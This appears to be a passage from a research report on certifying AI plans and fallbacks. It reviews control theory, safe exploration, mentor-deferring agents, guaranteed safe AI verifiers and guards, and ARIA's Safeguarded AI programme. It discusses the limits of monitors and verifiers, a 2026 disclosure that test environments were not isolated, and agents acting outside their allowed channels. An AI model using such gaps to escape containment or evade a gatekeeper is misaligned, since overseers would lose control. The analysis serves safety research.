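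Past runs replace the terminal safe set here, but the controller still needs a model to predict how it will get from its present state to a recorded one. The proof assumes that this model matches the real system exactly. If a push of 0.1 leaves the cart at 0.5, the record has no input for that position. Without any model, the controller could only replay a whole run from the same starting state, which is safe if the system is deterministic and nothing has changed.

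Later versions allow for disturbances in linear systems. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) fills in the gaps between safe states by averaging. If a correction of −0.4 takes the cart from 0.8 to 0.4, and the same correction takes it from 0.4 to 0, it must also take a cart at 0.6, halfway between, to 0.2. The paper uses linearity to prove that if the original sets are robustly invariant, the set containing every such average is too. Recorded runs can only approximate the original sets, because each run shows the effect of only one sequence of disturbances. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) requires every plan to end in a robustly invariant set built from past data.

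### Predicting from recordings

Linearity can also replace the equation the planner uses for prediction. Suppose nobody knows how the corridor cart responds to corrections, but a designer has recorded two of its moves.

| | Offset before | Correction | Offset after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded move A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recorded move B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| A plus four times B | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

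In a linear system, any weighted sum of possible moves is also a possible move. The last row therefore correctly predicts that a correction of −0.2 will take a cart from 0.8 to 0.6, without anyone writing down the equation x⁺ = x + u.

Willems and colleagues published the general result, which control engineers call the Fundamental Lemma, in 2005. It applies to a noise-free record from a linear, controllable system with n state variables whose dynamics don't change over time. The recorded inputs must be varied enough that no fixed linear equation holds for every stretch of n + L successive inputs. When they are, the weighted sums of recorded stretches of length L are exactly the input and output sequences of that length that the system can produce. *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control* (Berberich and Allgöwer, 2024) reviews controllers that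 plan with such sums, from the noise-free linear case to versions for noise and nonlinear systems.

These methods have no explicit model, but they make assumptions about the world. *Stability in data-driven MPC* (2022) accurately describes the record as an "implicit prediction model". In the table's data, the cart never goes more than 0.2 m from the middle. If the floor dropped away at 0.5 m, the record would be the same and the weighted sum would still predict 0.6, so only the assumption of linearity rules out the drop.

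The designer must also know an upper limit on the number of state variables. If each correction reached the wheels one step late, as in an earlier example, the correction still on its way would be a second state variable. The moves in the table don't include it, so predictions based on them would be wrong.

A guarantee also needs a bound on the sensor noise, just as tube MPC needs a bound on the pushes, because the prediction can amplify the noise. If the sensor reads 0.11 instead of 0.10 at the end of move B, the weight of four multiplies the error, and the sum predicts 0.64 instead of 0.60. *A novel constraint tightening approach for robust data-driven predictive control* (2022) credits Berberich and colleagues with first proving recursive feasibility, stability and robustness to measurement noise for such controllers. It also says that how much to tighten the limits when the data are noisy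 had no conclusive solution in this setting, and it proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for its own method.

### From safe places to their neighbours

If a system is not linear, an approver may still be able to generalise from the record by making the weaker assumption that places close to a safe place are probably safe too. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses this assumption to let a rover explore unknown terrain. Each place has a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and the rover can measure this value only by going there.

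Suppose the rover can stand on slopes of up to 25 degrees and measures 15 degrees where it is. If the slope can change by at most 2 degrees per metre, all the ground within 5 m is safe. As with the corridor floor between two readings, the conclusion depends on the assumed limit on how fast the slope changes, which the measurement cannot confirm.

A place must pass two more tests before the rover may enter it. The rover must be able to reach it in one step from a place it has already cleared, and must be able to return to the cleared places, possibly in several steps, through places it can already classify as safe. The return test keeps the rover out of a hollow with a gentle floor and sides too steep to climb. The rover gradually enlarges the region it can classify as safe by going to the permitted places where its estimates are least certain.

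Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen measurement accuracy, and never enters an unsafe place or gets stuck. The theorem assumes:

- a finite number of states and a starting set known to be safe;
- limits on how complex the safety function is and on how fast it can change between neighbouring states;
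- a known and deterministic rule for where each action leads.

The last assumption, that the rover already knows exactly where each command will take it, matters most for a fallback. The rover only has to learn which places are safe. If its wheels might slip on one slope, the planned way back might not exist, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Turchetta and colleagues treat all uncertainty about the environment as uncertainty about the safety value. They call the task impossible without any prior knowledge of that value, and hopeless unless the rover starts somewhere safe.

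### One way back for every possible world

A designer who is unsure where actions lead can spread belief over several models and require a minimum probability of return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines this requirement precisely. A system leaves its home state under an exploration policy, and its operators recall it at a random moment. The exploration policy is δ-safe if a single return policy can then bring the system home with probability at least δ. This probability averages over the belief about which world is real, chance within each world, and the moment of recall.

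The definition requires a single return policy because a way home can exist in every plausible world without the system knowing which one to take. In the paper's example, two worlds are equally likely, and the way home leads through an upper passage in one and a lower passage in the other. If the wrong passage is a dead end with no way out, any return policy succeeds with a probability of only 50 per cent. An approver therefore needs a certificate that names one course of action, which may respond to observations, and shows that it works across the worlds considered.

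Averaging the models into one is also a mistake. Suppose the way home is through a door that is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of opening the door, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The true probability is 50 per cent, because every attempt fails if the door is locked.

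Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They therefore replace the requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain step. In the door example, the penalty cancels the entire apparent chance of success, so the bound on the return probability is zero when the true probability is one half. Because the bound is conservative, a policy that meets the original requirement can fail the stricter one.

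The approver's belief must also link different places. If the approver believes that each patch of floor has a grip unrelated to the others, it learns nothing about the next patch from driving on a hundred. Moldovan and Abbeel note that safe exploration usually depends on such links, because the system must learn about a step before taking it. Any error in the belief then carries over into δ, and as with the oily floor, the record may never correct it.

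### Pessimism about events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter allow a very large range of world models and make the agent cautious instead of narrowing the range. The agent starts with a probability distribution over a countable set of models and updates it as observations arrive. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If its estimates suggest that a mentor, such as a human supervisor, might do much better, it is likely to let the mentor choose the action.

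Their safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, even if the designers can't define it. The set of models must contain the true world and, more generally, every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A program must be able to recognise the event within similar limits. Every reward the agent really receives must exceed some fixed positive amount. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chooses, is then at least

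1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in a particular twin of the true world. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero.

The proof therefore uses the two-worlds argument as a safeguard. Both worlds predict the same observations until E happens, so observations made before then cannot change the odds between them. An agent with a high enough β never drops the twin from its list, so the worst-case reward of causing E is always zero. The agent prefers any action with a better worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

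Such safety requires extreme pessimism. If the initial belief in the twin is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led experience beforehand would in practice raise the belief in the true world, but the belief in its twin rises with it. They also prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. But they give no practical algorithm for powerful agents, and their performance results give no time frame.

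The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, and the first hard stop on the loading dock is an unprecedented event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't make that stop on its own initiative, even if the brakes would work, so it will happen only if the mentor chooses to brake. Pessimism can keep a system away from states where it would need an untried fallback, but it can't certify that the fallback works.

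### Asking someone who knows

A system can ask a mentor for knowledge missing from its own record, but in practice it matters how often it must ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a series of T situations. In each, it can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series minus the agent's.

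The paper assumes local generalization, meaning that if the agent copies the action the mentor would take in a similar situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. Even under this assumption, the first theorem shows that if the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero as T grows, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

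The proof divides the range of situations into many short sections. Each has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. With L = 1, a million situations, 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, the agent asks no question in at least nine sections in ten, so it has to guess there. A wrong guess adds a risk of at most five in a million, but over the million situations the agent has about a two in three chance of causing a catastrophe. With a trillion situations, 100 million questions and 10 billion sections, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is below one in 100,000.

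The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class can have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations it can fit with every possible pattern of actions, but then the situations must come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, an adversary can choose the situations. Under either condition, the agent's regret and its rate of asking the mentor approach zero as T grows. The algorithm follows a learned policy when the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

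In this model, the agent's actions need not affect which situations come next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a similar agent could also earn high rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it could. They keep the simplicity conditions and extend local generalization to the next state. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent's average reward then approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls to zero, without resets and with infinitely many possible states. Earlier results by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues assumed finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one.

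The rate of asking may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the total number of questions in a run of length T grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). With n = 10 and everything else unchanged, the run must be about four million times longer to halve the bound on the rate of asking. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions.

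It also depends on measuring similarity correctly. If the description of the loading dock includes only position and speed, the distance between the oily spot and a dry one where the mentor approved an emergency stop is zero, so the agent doesn't ask the mentor. Local generalization is false under that description, and Plaut and colleagues note that without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the mentor's policy is easy to learn. They compare the ability their agent needs to that of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem.

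All these guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor brakes on the oily floor and goes over the edge, an agent that copies the mentor will too. The mentor also has only a finite record, so if nobody has ever tried the emergency stop on this part of the dock, neither of them can tell the two worlds apart. The mentor can then help only by knowing something else, such as where somebody spilled the oil.

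## What could someone approving an AI plan in an open world certify?

An approver who has to make assumptions about the world can at least ask for them in writing and have a computer check the plan against them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system or a plan it has produced meets the specification. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks only what the system proposes.

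Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The corridor cart's model, for example, takes an offset x and a correction u and returns every offset within 10 cm of x + u, and robust MPC checks the plan against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for household robots, medical advice and the climate, where nobody has an equation as simple as the cart's. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few.

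The table below ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The last column, which is not part of the original ranking, shows what an approver would be relying on.

| Level | World model | The approver relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | the training data resembling the real setting |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the simulator's past accuracy |
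| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | the choice of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | the experts |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | physics, and data about the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | no assumption about the world |

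Level 5 cannot certify an untried fallback, because the possible worlds it covers include the one with oil on the loading dock. It suits claims about the system's output alone, such as a guarantee that a program never sends a message longer than 200 characters. Level 4 is incomplete for a different reason, which Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate with toxicity: even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They expect real systems to mix levels, with stricter models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social phenomena.

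The specification can be similarly hard to write. Engineers routinely specify collision avoidance for robots, but a rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with the advice. A simple substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable planner optimises against it.

### How a small error rate adds up

A proof relative to a model leaves open how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is proven safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

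(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum chance of success is 90 per cent for 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Many wrong predictions do no harm, so a plan with a guarantee of 37 per cent may succeed much more often than that.

The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet, so an average error rate isn't enough. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in every run of 100 steps, at a random step. Each step then has a 1 per cent chance of containing the error, but the chance of an error-free run is zero, not the 37 per cent the formula would give.

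To guarantee 95 per cent over 100 steps, ε must be at most about 0.05 per cent. To establish this by testing with 95 per cent confidence, an approver would need about 5,800 independent predictions without an error. Safety engineers often ask for much higher reliability. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a million demands as an example of "rarely". If the whole 100-step plan counts as one demand, ε must be about one in 100 million, and the test would take some 300 million predictions. The test cases would also have to resemble the plans the AI system proposes, which is hard to arrange when a planner tends to select the plans its model is wrong about.

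Adding a fallback lowers the guarantee, because its steps count too and a safe state has to last indefinitely. If the chance of a model error at each step is a fixed ε above zero, the guarantee (1 − ε)ⁿ approaches zero as the number of steps n grows. An approver can use this formula to certify a safe state only if model errors become less and less likely once the system is there. If the chance of an error is 1 per cent in the first step and halves at every later one, the guarantee stays at about 98 per cent however long the system remains there. This may roughly describe a parked cart with its brakes on, but not a company waiting for a supplier's reply, where something unforeseen is about as likely to happen tomorrow as today.

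### Short approvals and the safe mode

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approving an AI system for a limited period. If the verifier has not approved the next period by the end of the current one, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because the verifier has fewer possible futures to examine.

Splitting a run into periods does not by itself reduce the risk. Ten periods of ten steps, each guaranteed at about 90 per cent, again give 37 per cent for the whole run. The benefit is that, between periods, the approver can measure the real state, correct the model or refuse to continue. MPC replans after every step for the same reason.

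Suppose the world model is wrong in 63 per cent of runs, a monitor detects the error every time, and the safe mode still works in nine out of ten of those runs. About 6 per cent of all runs would end badly. But if the safe mode relies on the same mistaken assumption as the plan, it could fail in every one of those runs, and 63 per cent would end badly.

The safe mode therefore needs its own certificate, which must hold whenever the monitor might raise an alarm and when the period ends. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so they ask for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The braking cart could likewise plan its emergency stops for the wet floor's deceleration of 1.5 metres per second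 squared, reserving 0.33 m for them, while its normal stops assume the usual 2.

The verifier must also finish checking each period of operation before that period is due to start. If it takes 20 minutes to check 15 minutes of operation, and can begin each check only when the previous period starts, the system spends 5 of every 20 minutes in safe mode. That may be acceptable for a warehouse cart, but not for a hospital's power supply.

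### Can a wide enough model include causes nobody listed?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of faults in its own code, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

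Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models or collect the data. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals need are far beyond the state of the art. Dickson concludes that the best anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short time.

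A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it doesn't engage with what Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which includes much narrower guarantees. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a guarantee that requires no simulation of a human body. Dickson's conclusion is also compatible with most of control engineering. The tube around the corridor cart's path is a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time, and it is useful because the approximation has a stated margin of error.

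Supporters of guaranteed safe AI rely on the same feature. They say that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the real outcome is always among the possibilities it allows. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. Because an error bound limits effects, the designer doesn't have to list their causes. The cart's bound of 0.1 m per step, for example, covers a nudge from a passer-by as well as one from a dog or a falling box that the designer never thought of.

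This works only for causes whose effects stay within the bound. The designer can widen the bound to cover more causes, but only up to the 0.5 m per step that the cart's steering can correct. Some causes involve things the model leaves out, such as the woman under the Cruise taxi. An unlisted cause may also disable the fallback, for example by cutting the power to the steering. The designer could add a steering failure to the model, but then no plan would pass on a floor that slopes towards a wall.

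An over-approximation can therefore cover unlisted causes when something limits their combined effect on every quantity that the specification and the fallback depend on. Physical limits sometimes do this. For example, a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, whatever has gone wrong in its software, but the effects of an email have no comparable limit.

In an online discussion, a commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that making the world model cautious helps little, because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world at all. Suppose an AI system writes a program, and the approver wants to reject it if it contains an unknown security flaw. A cautious model that cannot tell flawed programs from sound ones must reject both, so the approver needs a model that can tell them apart in order to approve anything useful.

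Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry about complexity by arguing that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if it predicts the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument seems weakest to me, because a harmful plan needs only one route that works, while a certificate has to cover every route the world might take. An AI system can also predict the world well without giving the approver a model to inspect.

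For human behaviour, they suggest listing what each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. If a supplier might accept an offer, refuse it, ignore it or publish it, the plan must be safe in all four cases. A fallback that needs the supplier's goodwill fails this test, so the company must be able to carry out the fallback alone.

Some defenders of certification would have the verifier show only that a backup controller could still take over during the next short period, as in the black-box Simplex architecture, rather than that the system is safe in every respect. People would then not have to specify everything they want from the system, but they would still need a correct model of the states from which the backup works.

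The remaining defence is to monitor the plan as it runs. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes the open world as containing unknown failure modes and new categories and behaviours. In later slides, Dietterich (2025) reports major improvements over more than ten years of research on detecting anomalies in images, but states that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. A certificate that depends on a monitor therefore has to state which kinds of surprise the monitor can detect. Dietterich also recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal an unknown failure mode before it causes harm. For a fallback, a near miss might be an emergency stop that succeeded with 2 cm to spare when the model had predicted 20 cm.

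### Guards with simpler models

Engineers can put a simple guard around a complicated system instead of trying to model everything. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard checks a proposed action by simulating it, so the guard is only as good as its model. If a self-driving car's vision system misses a pedestrian, a perfectly verified guard that uses the same model of the road will approve hitting the pedestrian. The designer has to assure that model or give the guard a simpler one that engineers can assure.

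Automatic emergency braking is an example of the simpler kind. It needs little more than a radar and the equations for braking, and engineers can assure it within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on motorways at less than 80 miles per hour. But an emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, and the brakes may come on when the main system was about to steer around the obstacle.

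Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The middle layer, which has its own learned model, detects an unidentified and possibly dangerous object and changes lanes early. If the middle layer misses the object, the emergency brake is still available. Nobody can fully assure the middle layer, but it only has to reduce how often the car needs to brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is difficult to show how much protection different models give in a particular case, because the models may fail together.

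In the long run, they would prefer to assure the main world model. Most vision systems work backwards from an image to the objects that produced it. An alternative is to predict what the sensors will show next and correct the model when the prediction is wrong, so that every moment of driving tests it. But like any monitor, this cannot test an emergency stop the car has not yet made.

Their advice for general-purpose AI is more limited because designers do not know where people will use it and cannot list the hazards in advance. In 2024, they thought language models had no world model. The case for an outside guard holds even if language models do have one, because an accurate model inside a neural network would be of little use to an approver who could not examine it.

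In the longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They also distinguish safe failures, such as a train halting, from unsafe ones, such as a train crashing. Whether a halted train is safe depends on where the designer draws the system's boundary. They observe that serious accidents often result from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified, or from a boundary that leaves out the people and organisations around the machine. When driverless taxis blocked San Francisco's junctions during the power cut, each had failed safely according to its own specification.

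### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier between the AI system and the world.

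ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with Dalrymple, explains why the programme changed course. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme. It cancelled the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. Dalrymple broadened the programme's toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

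In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for specialised AI to the toolkit. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board, but the proofs took a lot of work. Ammann expects that proofs will take much less work with AI.

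The stated reasons for the change are speed and politics, so it is not evidence that world models of the physical world are impossible. It does move the programme's first applications to a setting that is easier to model, because a program's text determines most of what the program does. There is no such text for a supplier or a pedestrian.

Certifying physical systems remains a later goal. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify as a single system, and the thesis lists energy dispatch and supply chains among the possible applications. It also predicts that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. A regulator who receives a proof will need good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use, not a slightly different one.

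### Two plans on an approver's desk

ARIA's list includes both energy dispatch and supply chains, but they can give an approver very different problems. Suppose an approver must decide whether to let one AI system control a large battery on the power grid for 15 minutes, and whether to let another negotiate with a factory's suppliers for a week. The details below are invented.

| | Fifteen minutes of battery dispatch | A week of negotiation |
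|---|---|---|
| What is the safe state? | No power flows and the cells stay cool | No offers are open and the factory has enough parts |
| Who must cooperate? | The switchgear, the cooling system and other power stations | Suppliers and a human buyer |
| What does stopping leave undone? | Others must replace the missing power | Open offers, approaching deadlines and whatever the agent has disclosed |
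| Which assumptions has someone tested? | Power limits, switchgear and short forecasts | The agent's permissions, but few of the suppliers' reactions |
| How long does the fallback last? | Perhaps weeks, if the cooling works | Until the remaining stock no longer covers the delivery time |

The battery holds 9 megawatt-hours and must never fall below 2. Its electronics can deliver at most 10 megawatts, or 2.5 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes, which takes about 2.8 out of storage if a tenth is lost on the way. The battery will therefore hold at least 6.2 megawatt-hours afterward, whatever the AI system commands and however wrong its forecasts are. This bound is a sound over-approximation that covers causes nobody listed, as long as the electronics stay within their limit. Engineers can test the limit and the switchgear beforehand.

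The battery's certificate doesn't cover the effect on the grid. If the battery is delivering 8 megawatts when it disconnects, other power stations have to replace them at once. This would barely affect a grid with 1,000 megawatts in reserve. But if 500 identical batteries use the same world model and monitor, one unusual event could disconnect them all and remove 4,000 megawatts. An approver who assesses each battery separately would pass all 500 plans. The grid operator would have to limit how many batteries may share a fallback, or require them to disconnect at different times.

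In the negotiation, the obvious fallback is to stop the agent and let a human buyer take over. Suppose the factory has parts for five days and an emergency order takes three days to arrive. The buyer can then keep production running only if the agent stops by the end of the second day. On the fourth day, the agent may have broken no rule and may be close to an excellent deal, but production will stop if the talks collapse. Like the braking cart, the agent has passed its point of no return. With ten days' stock, the buyer could take over at any time during the week, so the approver could make the plan recoverable by ordering more parts before the agent starts.

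Longer plans also have weaker guarantees. If the model is wrong with probability at most 1 per cent per step, the guarantee is 86 per cent for 15 one-minute steps of dispatch and 13 per cent for a negotiation of 200 messages. The operator can also check the battery's one-minute forecasts against the outcomes 1,440 times a day, while a supplier's reaction to a careless message may not show until a contract comes up for renewal months later.

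Stopping the agent does not cancel its offers. If the factory needs 10,000 parts and the agent has offered to buy that many from each of three suppliers, all three may accept after it stops. The approver could require that only one offer is open at a time, that it expires after a day and that it binds the company only when a person signs the order. The company can then owe for at most 10,000 parts, however the suppliers behave. A spending limit on the agent's account would give less protection, because it caps what the agent can pay but not what the company might owe. Even the stricter rules depend on a court not holding the company to a promise the agent made in an unsigned message.

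They also assume that the agent cannot act outside the channels it has been given. An approver should have someone test this, because developers disclosed in 2026 that some test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. A verifier can help, since permissions and signatures are properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar guarantees among the easier early goals, such as machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI hardware that stops working after a set time.

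No such rule can make a disclosure reversible. If the agent tells a supplier that production will stop on Friday without new parts, the supplier can raise its price, and the buyer can't take the information back. The buyer can prevent this by withholding the production schedule from the agent, but the agent will then have to negotiate without knowing how urgent the order is.
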